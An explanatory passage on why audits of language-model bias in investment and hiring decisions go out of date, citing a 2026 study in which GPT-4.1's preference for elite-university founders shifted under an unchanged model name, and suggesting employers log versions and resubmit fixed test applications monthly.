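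Finally, the model may change after the audit. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models whether to invest in a start-up and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. One of them, GPT-4.1, received exactly the same prompts in September 2025 and September 2026, under a model name that includes its release date. Its preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a preference for French over White American names disappeared. The overall pattern had changed by more than chance would explain, although no single change was clear-cut after Facchini allowed for differences between individual names. (A preference for elite universities may be legitimate, but a change in it still makes the old audit out of date.)

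The other three models from 2025 could no longer be tested, because their developers had retired two and the hosting service had withdrawn the third from the kind of access Facchini used. Replacements sometimes showed the same preference in a different form. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, however, those from elite universities received €30,435 more than others from the older model and €9,403 more from its successor. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have thought the preference was shrinking.

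Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, while New York lets employers rely on an audit for up to a year. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response and repeating the audit whenever the model changes. A version record may not be enough, because GPT-4.1's results changed while its name stayed the same. An employer can also resubmit a fixed set of test applications every month. Priest did something similar over a shorter period and found that 97.2% of GPT-4o-mini's new decisions matched the old ones. If one month's verdicts differ from the previous month's more often than two runs on the same day differ from each other, the model has probably changed and the employer should repeat the full audit.
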